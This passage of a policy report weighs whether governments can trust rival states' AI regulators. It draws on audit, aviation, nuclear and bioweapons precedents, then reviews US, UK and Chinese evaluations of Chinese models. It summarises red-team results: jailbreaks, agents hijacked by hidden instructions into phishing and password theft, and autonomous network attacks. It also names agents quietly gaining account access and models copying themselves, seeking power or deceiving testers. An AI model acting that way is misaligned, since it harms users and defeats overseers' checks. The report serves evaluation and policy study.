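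The four regimes are also hard to rank by skill, because testing methods are behind the technology everywhere. Sayash Kapoor of the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. Evaluators used to check only the end result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, so they would miss a serious mistake along the way. An agent that had quietly gained access to other accounts could pass the same check. In any of the four regimes, a clearance based on such a test would be weak evidence that an agent does not seek power.

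### Expertise in one office, authority in another

The table treats each regulator as a single body, but in Washington and Beijing the people who understand a model can rarely act on a finding. Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap". It compares the two governments on five functions: technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political decisions. It finds no agency in either government that combines them.

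In the United States, CAISI has the testers but no control over releases. The security agencies have authority and classified knowledge but were not built to evaluate models. Treasury Secretary Bessent largely handles the diplomacy. He has the president's confidence, but his staff is small and his department has rarely dealt with AI. In China, the CAC can keep a service off the market, but research institutes have much of the ability to test for dangerous behaviour. The foreign ministry represents the country in AI talks but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the other agencies. Asia Society also sees no sign that Chinese evaluators work as closely with developers as CAISI does, or that they have similar links to biosecurity and cybersecurity experts for classified testing.

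This gap weakens indirect assurance on both sides. If Bessent told his Chinese counterpart that American models were safe, he would be passing on a judgement that his own department couldn't check, from testers who couldn't have acted on a bad result. The Chinese official would then have to find someone able to assess the claim and persuade the security ministries to accept that person's opinion. A technical reservation could easily be lost along the way without anyone intending to deceive. Direct contact between the two countries' testers would help, but according to Asia Society, US officials, including those from CAISI, have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

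Asia Society points out that the 2024 Geneva dialogue, which both sides staffed mainly with diplomats and other generalists, did not survive the change of administration in Washington. It does not claim that better organisation would be enough, since mistrust and rivalry remain fundamental. The June order narrows the American gap between expertise and authority by giving the NSA a larger part in testing. That is not clearly an improvement for a foreign government, because the NSA is the agency least likely to show its results to China.

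## What happened when states relied on each other's regulators

Governments already rely on each other's regulators in other fields, and have sometimes learned only later what a foreign regulator had missed. Company audits are the closest precedent politically, because the United States and China spent more than a decade arguing over them. Aircraft certification, nuclear material accounting and the ban on biological weapons show other ways such reliance can work or fail.

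### Chinese companies on American stock exchanges

An auditor's opinion is a kind of clearance. The auditor has access to a company's books and states that its accounts meet a standard, and investors who can't see the books rely on that statement. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the auditors of companies that sell shares in the United States. Many of these auditors are abroad, and the board has inspected foreign firms since 2005, according to its *Inspections of Non-U.S. Firms*.

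The board also has a rule about relying on foreign regulators. The text is in *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule 3101*, from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. If a foreign firm asks the board to rely on its home country's inspection, the board must consider how independent and rigorous the home system is. Before inspecting the firm, it decides "the degree, if any" to which it can use the home inspection, so it may rely on it only partly or not at all.

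The PCAOB never got far enough with China to make that judgement. The law firm Clifford Chance (2022) traces the dispute to a 2009 Chinese rule. It required approval from the China Securities Regulatory Commission before auditors could send working papers involving state secrets abroad or foreign regulators could inspect Chinese auditors. In 2010 the PCAOB asked to inspect the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks, and Chinese authorities refused. In 2012 the SEC charged the affiliates with failing to produce documents, and the parties later settled.

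By 2021 more than 50 jurisdictions complied with the PCAOB's requirements, and only China and Hong Kong did not, according to the SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations*. The PCAOB (2021) formally declared that it could not inspect 15 firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. It reported that these firms had signed the audit reports of 191 public companies, worth about 1.9 trillion dollars, in the 13 months to September 2021.

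The Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing the working papers before the Americans saw them. *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) quotes the board's reply that it had met similar legal requirements elsewhere and had reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. The board was evidently willing to get documents through a foreign government, but not on China's terms. The review threatened the last of the five conditions for a clearance to count as evidence, that findings reach the other government unaltered.

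Meanwhile, investors were relying on Chinese supervision by default. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that employees had invented sales worth roughly 300 million dollars. Later that year Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB found for three years in a row that Chinese authorities had kept it from inspecting the company's auditor. Congress shortened the period to two years in December 2022.

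Refusal of access was enough to trigger the ban, so nobody had to prove that a company's accounts were false. This avoided a common problem, where a government needs evidence of a violation before it can demand the access required to find that evidence.

### How the Americans tested the promise

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed a protocol. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement lists three provisions:

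- The PCAOB alone chooses the firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors see complete working papers and can keep what they need.
- They can interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits.

These are central to two of the five conditions. If the home government chose which audits were inspected, inspectors might never see the ones that mattered, and if it edited the papers, they would see an altered version.

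The board then sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to test whether China would keep its word, according to PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022). They chose to inspect KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and deliberately included the kinds of audit that China had previously refused to open, such as those of large state-owned enterprises. They asked for documents in two batches to see whether both would arrive on time, and both did. On the first day, one firm disclosed new information that led the inspectors to add another audit. A government that receives only a finished clearance cannot follow up a lead like that.

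This was the first time China had let audit records leave the mainland for inspection, according to the South China Morning Post. In December the PCAOB withdrew its finding of obstruction, which removed the immediate threat of delisting.

The threat probably explains much of the change, because Chinese officials had resisted since 2010 and signed when many of their companies were about to lose access to American investors. The United States obtained the right to inspect for itself, although the inspections still took place in cooperation with Chinese regulators. It did not become more confident in those regulators' own findings.

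### What the deficiency rates say about Chinese supervision

The first inspection reports came out in May 2023. Inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four they reviewed at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong (PCAOB, 2023). A deficiency was serious if the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it.

PCAOB's *2022 Inspection KPMG Huazhen LLP* (2023) reports that, for one client, the firm listed accounting entries that met its own criteria for possible fraud, then checked only some of them without a proper reason for leaving out the rest. To test whether the same client's assets had kept their value, it relied on a report that the client's specialist had written the year before. For another client, which controlled part of its business through contracts rather than ownership, the firm did little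 more than read a legal opinion when looking for events that might have changed that control.

None of the four cases led to a correction of the company's accounts. The PCAOB cautions that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong, because inspectors see the auditor's records and the company's public statements but not the company's own books. The audit opinions may all have been correct, but the firm might have signed the same opinions if the accounts had been false, so they were weaker evidence that the accounts were accurate than investors would have assumed.

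The inspection results could suggest that Chinese supervision was worthless. Across the 157 firms that the PCAOB inspected in 2022, its staff expected about 40% of audits to have such deficiencies. If the true rate at the two Chinese firms had been the same, and the inspectors had picked eight audits at random, the chance of finding seven or more deficient ones would have been less than 1%.

But the inspectors selected audits for risk rather than at random, and they deliberately included sensitive ones. The PCAOB also said that the number and type of problems matched what it had found in first inspections in other countries. The right comparison is therefore with other countries' auditors at their first PCAOB inspection, and the Chinese firms look ordinary by that standard.

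The rates show that years of domestic supervision had not brought these audits up to the American standard, but they don't show why. Chinese regulators may have checked only for compliance with Chinese rules, which would be a failure of coverage, or they may have missed the weaknesses. Nothing in the reports suggests that they found the problems and hid them, but an investor who had relied on their supervision instead of American inspection would still have been wrong about most of the audits the inspectors opened.

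Later events suggest that access has to be maintained. In November 2023 the board fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*. In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators that new board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, according to Roland's *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026). In October Demetrios Logothetis became the first PCAOB chairman to visit China, where he spent four days and watched inspections in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that the Americans insisted they had not lowered their standards for inspections in China.

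George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, has questioned the American inspectors' own results. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026), he points out that the share of deficient audits at the four largest American firms fell from 20% in the 2024 inspections to 8% in the 2025 inspections. The SEC had meanwhile replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Kramer suspects that someone removed findings before publication, though he calls any explanation speculative because the process is secret. Better auditing may account for some of the drop. If he is right, a foreign government that had judged the PCAOB reliable in 2022 would have had to revise that judgement three years later, with little evidence beyond the suspiciously good results.

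### The aircraft that the world accepted on American authority

In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, other states relied on a United States regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and other countries' authorities then approved it without repeating the FAA's work. Under the usual agreements, the authority of the country that designs an aircraft examines it in full, and the others concentrate on selected points. The FAA had an excellent record, and few foreign regulators could have matched its expertise.

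The FAA in turn relied on Boeing. American law lets it delegate certification tasks to the manufacturer's employees, and during the project it delegated approval of most of the detailed plans. A foreign government that accepted the FAA's certificate was therefore relying partly on the work of Boeing staff, much as a government that relies on a Chinese filing relies partly on the provider's self-assessment.

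The critical part was the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the amount it could move the tail surface each time it activated from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA specialists who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the extension to lower speeds when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the training requirements. In a January 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the specialists about the extension.

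On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off the software on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The crew could not overcome it, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure and let the rest of the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. That December the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that, without a correction, the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The public learned of the estimate a year later, from a congressional hearing.

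Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 in a similar way, killing 157 people. Foreign regulators then stopped waiting for the FAA:

| Date in March 2019 | What the authorities did |
|---|---|
| 11 | China grounds its fleet, then the world's largest for this model; Indonesia follows. The FAA tells other regulators that the aircraft is airworthy. |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Britain and others ground or ban it, and the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) does so for all its members. The FAA says it has no basis for a grounding. |
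| 13 | Canada bans it, citing satellite data on the two flights. The United States grounds it a few hours later. |

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the most information about the Boeing 737 MAX but was the last to ground it. Its officials said they were waiting for data, which was reasonable, but they were also judging a certificate that their own agency had issued to the country's largest exporter. Foreign regulators did not have this conflict of interest, and their countries would have suffered much of the harm from a third crash. China was right to ground the aircraft, but it acted first during a trade war with the United States, and outsiders could not tell how far safety alone explained its speed.

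Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including China's, reviewed the certification. Their October 2019 report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that Boeing had given information about MCAS in fragments to separate groups at the FAA, so nobody there could easily see what the complete system did. It also found signs that Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf faced undue pressure. The first condition to fail was therefore that the regulator sees what matters. The December estimate points to another failure, because the FAA did not publish a worrying finding.

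The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. This time other regulators did their own checks before approving it. EASA examined the whole flight control system, flew its own tests and gave its approval in January 2021, with conditions that differed from the American ones. For instance, it let pilots silence a distracting false warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and at first barred the aircraft from certain precision approaches. It also got Boeing to agree to develop a further source of sensor data. China ran its own test flight in August 2021 and approved the modified design that December, but Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the aircraft again until January 2023.

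Foreign regulators could have done these reviews before the crashes. They hadn't because duplicating the FAA's work seemed wasteful, and it usually was. A company hid information, and reliance on another state's regulator failed even though that state's government did not want its aircraft to crash and most of the foreign authorities were friendly to the United States. This is discouraging for rival states, which would start with less goodwill and less information.

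### Nuclear accounts and the people who check them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most developed method for using a state's domestic oversight without trusting it. Under its standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons, published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153, each state must run its own system for accounting for nuclear material. The IAEA must make full use of that system and verify its findings with independent measurements and observations.

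The accounting itself resembles that of a warehouse. For each area of a plant, the operator starts with the measured stock at the beginning of the period, adds what came in and subtracts what went out. The difference between this figure and the stock actually measured at the end is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg. Its books should show 530 kg. If the operator measures 527 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. The gap may be a measuring error or material stuck in pipes, or somebody may have taken the plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly what a first bomb would need, so a 3 kg gap would justify questions but not alarm.

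An operator who stole plutonium could falsify the books, so the inspectors also weigh and sample some items themselves and compare the results with the declared values. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. How often the inspectors come depends partly on how good the state's system is, including how independent it is of the plant operators. A state with a better regulator therefore gets lighter inspections, but it is still inspected however good its regulator is.

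Even this method has limits. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measuring error amounts to 80 kg, ten times the quantity the IAEA worries about. The accounts also cover only what the state declares. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre through the 1980s and found its declared material in order, while Iraq was using undeclared buildings there and other sites to develop ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Although Iraq's accounts were adequate evidence about the material in them, they revealed almost nothing about whether Iraq was building a weapon. The world learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in 1991. In response, the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it.

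### Euratom, and two neighbours who inspect each other

Euratom, the European atomic energy community founded in 1957, had its own inspectors before the IAEA's standard agreement existed. They work for the European Commission, not the country they inspect. During the Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiations in the 1960s, West European states wanted Euratom's inspections to be enough. The Soviet Union objected that a group of allies would be inspecting itself.

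Under the compromise signed in 1973, Euratom keeps the accounts of nuclear material and carries out inspections, and the IAEA verifies its findings. Since 1992 the two have shared equipment and divided the work to avoid duplication, but each still draws its own conclusions. Euratom's multinational staff makes it harder for any one government to pressure the inspectors, but outsiders accepted the arrangement because the IAEA could check the results. The Soviet objection to allies inspecting one another would apply equally to a British clearance of an American AI model.

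Brazil and Argentina went further, even though both had built enrichment plants in secret and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. After civilian governments replaced their military rulers, the presidents began visiting each other's sensitive sites in 1987. In 1991, before either country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Inspectors from each country examine the other's plants for the agency. The two states also signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, under which the IAEA verifies the material too.

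This arrangement is stronger than relying on a neighbour's regulator because an Argentine reports on a Brazilian plant and has every reason to notice a discrepancy. It therefore secures one condition, the willingness to report a breach. But it relies on direct access to the plants, and it followed a political reconciliation that had already made both governments want to reassure each other. It would be optimistic to expect similar inspections to create such a reconciliation between Washington and Beijing.

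ABACC's history also offers some hope that states can allow inspections without revealing secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect its technology. After months of argument, the two sides agreed on checks that kept the centrifuges largely hidden but let inspectors examine enough of the surrounding equipment to track the uranium going in and out. Inspectors could check the agreed limit without learning how the centrifuges worked, because the limit applied to the uranium.

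### The programme that no declaration mentioned

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has no inspectors, and makes each state responsible for enforcing the ban on its own territory. A state that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, so other members were in effect relying on Soviet institutions to restrain the Soviet government.

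The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, along with the United States and Britain. Around the time it joined, it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. It created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines, to hide much of the work. At its height the wider programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. From 1987 members exchanged yearly declarations about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but the Soviet declarations did not mention weapons work.

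They would not have mentioned a breach whether or not there was one, so they were not evidence either way. This was a clear case of a state-backed breach. Skilled testers would not have helped, because no domestic body had both the power to enter the laboratories and the freedom to tell foreigners what it found.

The first strong clue came on 2 April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and drifted over a residential and industrial district. At least 66 people died. Soviet health officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security police took away hospital records. The United States raised its suspicions publicly in 1980, but the Soviet account could have been true, since people do catch anthrax from meat. When Soviet doctors presented it to American scientists in 1988, some found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and prominent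 opponent of biological weapons.

Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept notes and tissue samples from the victims. The samples showed that the victims had breathed in the spores, which the pathologists were able to publish in 1993. Meselson and his colleagues interviewed families in Sverdlovsk and mapped where each patient had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died in villages further along the same line. The team published these findings in 1994.

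By then the programme's existence was no longer in doubt. Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had defected to Britain in October 1989 and described it. American and British officials confronted Moscow in 1990, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites, where Soviet hosts restricted what they could see and gave evasive answers. Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party in Sverdlovsk at the time of the leak, acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused it. Russia also admitted to the treaty's other members that it had inherited an offensive programme. In its compliance reports in the 2020s, the United States has continued to accuse Russia of maintaining one.

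The case is a reason for caution about relying on insiders to expose a large violation. If only 1,000 people understood what the programme was for, and each had the same independent chance of revealing it to foreigners in any year, that chance would have to be about 1 in 20,000 for the secret to have a 50% probability of lasting 15 years. A state can apparently keep the chance that low by telling most of its staff little and forbidding them to travel.

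The Soviet Union also had trouble verifying American compliance. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed this was a lie. He changed his mind after visiting American sites in December 1991, and emigrated to the United States the next year. The American declaration had failed to reassure Soviet officials for two decades because they could not tell that it was honest.

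### How far the cases apply to AI

Nuclear accounting depends on the fact that removing material leaves less of it behind. If somebody takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, a careful measurement can reveal the loss. Copying a model's weights leaves the original files intact, so inspectors have no missing quantity to detect. They can count the chips in a data centre, but computing power is only an indirect indicator of whether a red line has been crossed.

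A certified aircraft also changes little. Airlines can't alter its flight controls without approval, and when Boeing's design proved dangerous, regulators knew exactly which aircraft to ground. A developer can retrain a model in a few days, and the old clearance may then be of little use to a foreign government. Changes made after a review can be dangerous even in aircraft. The fatal change to the MAX extended software that part of the FAA had already considered.

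Foreign aviation authorities had power over the MAX because airlines wanted to fly it in their countries. Similarly, the threat of delisting worked on China because Chinese companies wanted American investors. Foreign regulators have the same kind of power over AI models that companies sell abroad, and could insist on their own tests as EASA did. They don't have it over a model that a company uses only internally or builds for its own country's army, and no developer needs a rival government's permission to train a model at home.

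Biological weapons research resembles AI more closely, since it too is hard to tell from civilian work. But training the most capable AI models takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are harder to hide than a room of fermenters. Modifying an existing model takes far fewer chips.

A greater worry is how long the remedies took. The United States got access to Chinese auditors 12 years after it first asked to inspect them, and Yeltsin's admission came 13 years after the Sverdlovsk leak. An audit from 2010 or a weapons laboratory from 1979 was still worth investigating by then. But a frontier model is out of date within a year or two, so if a government learned of a breach a decade later, its rival would have long since replaced the system with a more capable one.

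## Checking a regulator's claims against outside evidence

A government that doubts a rival's AI regulator can test the models the regulator has let through, and it can do this within weeks. The American and British testing institutes published results for Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched it, without having to ask the Chinese regulator, the CAC, for its findings.

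### What a failed test proves and what a pass leaves open

If a model the regulator cleared fails an independent test, the regulator may not have looked for the problem, may have looked but lacked the skill to find it, or may have found it and kept quiet. The failure alone doesn't show which of these happened.

A regulator's published rules can help show whether it cleared a dangerous model because of a gap in its rules, a lack of skill, or dishonesty. China's safety standard for generative AI contains no test of hacking ability, so a cleared model that can hack shows a gap in the standard. To judge the regulator's skill, a foreign laboratory could repeat a test that the standard does contain. The standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, so the laboratory could write 500 such questions to the Chinese specification and put them to 20 cleared models.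 If several models scored far below 95%, either the companies' self-assessments were wrong or the officials who accepted them were careless. Proving dishonesty would require further evidence, such as a leaked memo showing that officials had seen the bad results.

A failed test in Washington can also mislead, because the model may have honestly passed its assessment in Beijing. The laboratory may have a different version from the one the provider assessed, or the provider may filter answers in its Chinese service with software that isn't part of the published model.

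Passing an outside test adds little to a regulator's clearance as evidence of compliance. In the earlier worked example, a government was 86% confident after a clearance that its rival was complying. Suppose the government now tests the company's released model itself, and its test catches 80% of the company breaches that the regulator missed and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the government's confidence rises to about 88%. The chance of a state-backed breach stays at about 11%, because a forbidden model in a military laboratory doesn't affect how a published one performs.

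### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Testers also hid instructions in the material that AI agents were working on. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on leading American models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

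DeepSeek offers its chatbot to the Chinese public, so it needs a filing number. A model can probably pass the Chinese refusal test and still do badly at refusing CAISI's requests, which were about crime, because the Chinese questions are largely about political and social content.

Another result suggests that Chinese rules do affect what they cover. In November 2025 CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A developer worried about regulation of Chinese-language content might well produce this pattern, although Chinese training texts could produce it too.

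The 2026 assessments focus more on ability. DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI (2026) placed it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public, which DeepSeek could not have trained on. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science test to rule out a mistake in its own set-up. DeepSeek need not have lied, since a company can report only the tests on which it does well. But China's filing process relies heavily on companies' self-assessments, and this case shows that these can be too favourable.

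To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. The method treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The probability of success is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), so it is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task about 14 times higher. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

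In July came CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a model from a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu. Some of its results, with those for DeepSeek V4 Pro, show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer expert science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewrite programs in another language | 44% | 42% | 78% | 80% |
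| CTF-Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 32% (estimate) | 39% | 71% | 66% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into attacks | Not tested | 21% | 41% | 57% |

All four models score similarly on the science questions, but the American ones score far higher on the other tests. A regulator that used only the science questions would not learn which models could help a hacker.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved developing a working attack without any malicious wording. It answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so this doesn't establish that GLM-5.2 would help anyone make a weapon. Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking ability or safeguards, so outsiders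 had no company results to compare.

Kimi K3 came closer to the red line on cyberattacks. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, wrote in *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) that the model could compete with the latest from leading American laboratories. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) suggests that this is not true of hacking. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running an attacker's own code on the target, in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The assessment also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models.

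In one of ten attempts, though, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it a way in. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the 10% figure is very imprecise. The simulated network also had no defenders.

A Chinese official could reply that American oversight had allowed the release of models that were better at such attacks. Four closed models already available to the public had completed the same attack, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. The difference is that American developers put safeguards around those models, and the testers had switched off some of those safeguards.

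CAISI's assessments omit much of the Beijing list of red lines. They don't test whether a model copies itself, seeks power or deceives its testers, and neither does China's own standard. A CAISI report that finds no problem with a Chinese model is therefore evidence about hacking and some kinds of refusal, but not about the other red lines.

### A rival agency as judge

When CAISI released its first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. After that, a Chinese reader would have found it hard to see the testers as neutral. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the AI developer Eric Hartford objects that the report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft. He is right that a model's failure to refuse harmful requests is a different problem from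 spyware. But his objection is to how officials presented the results, and it does not undermine the measurements.

A more technical reason for caution is that CAISI tested the models differently. It ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but tested the safeguards of American models as the public gets them, including extra filters around the model. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might have behaved differently. The comparison is fair if the worry is a criminal who downloads the model, but it is a poor test of whether the CAC was right to clear the service that Chinese customers use.

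CAISI's reports since 2025 have also concentrated on Chinese models. Officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing model assessments, but its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both appeared in July, so the halt evidently did not cover Chinese models at first. In late 2024, under its earlier name, the centre had published the results of tests it ran with UK AISI on two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports on Chinese models include American ones only as comparisons, but a Chinese analyst can still learn about American models from them. One report about a Beijing company shows how well Mythos Preview attacks browsers with its outer safeguards off.

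In its favour, CAISI credits Chinese models when they do well. It reported, for example, that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. More importantly, Chinese scientists who distrust the results can download the same models and run the public benchmarks themselves. This makes false claims about open-weight models easy to expose, so even a hostile tester has a reason to be careful.

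British figures also agree reasonably well with the American ones. UK AISI's July 2026 comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones for people with a general technical background to ones for experts. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which CAISI had also compared it to. On the simulated company network, it was nearly seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI and CAISI work closely together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a Chinese or Indian laboratory would be.

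The institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. It also warns that the past gap doesn't predict how soon open models will match the latest jumps in closed ones. The open models' safeguards hardly hindered the tests, and when DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a task, the testers usually just asked again. One long attempt on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, compared with $85 for the Anthropic models.

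A regulator that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can order the company to switch the model off. But once a company has published a model's weights, neither the company nor a regulator can recall the copies, so a mistaken clearance is permanent in practice.

### A monitor based in Beijing

Some outside evidence comes from within China. Concordia AI tests Chinese and Western models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its first report, *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, gives models a Risk Index in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Loss of control is largely missing from CAISI's reports on Chinese models.

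The index combines what a model can do with how safely it behaves. Concordia's calculation is more elaborate, but a simple version multiplies a model's ability, out of 100, by the share of dangerous requests it fulfils. A very able model that scores 80 and fulfils 10% of these requests gets an index of 8, while a weaker one that scores 50 but fulfils 60% gets 30.

Over the year before that first report, the highest index so far rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The GPT and Claude families stayed low in all four areas, while DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and later declined. This ranking is more persuasive than the same one from CAISI, because a group working in Beijing has little to gain from making American models look safer than Chinese ones.

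The results from 2026 are more worrying. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse had improved by the first quarter, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August the group reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a second version of the platform only on 19 July, so a change of method might explain some of the rise.

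A rise in the highest index so far doesn't show that models in general are getting worse, because that maximum can never fall and a single bad model can raise it while all the others improve. A low index also doesn't show that a model complies with a red line that forbids an ability. In the simple version above, the model with the low index is the more capable one, and if its weights were public, somebody could train away the refusals that keep the index low. Like every outside tester, Concordia can't test a model that its developer keeps to itself.

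### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

In August 2026 Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company would use the delay to test and strengthen its safeguards, and that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights.

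The available evidence suggests that Z.ai made the decision to delay itself. The company announced and explained the delay, and neither Axios nor the more technical account in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions an order from a regulator. Officials may still have had some influence. They had been talking to several companies since June about restricting foreign access to advanced models, and Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* lists Zhipu, Z.ai's former name, among those companies. If Z.ai did decide alone, the delay is evidence that one Chinese company takes cyber risk seriously, but not that China's oversight would have stopped a company that didn't.

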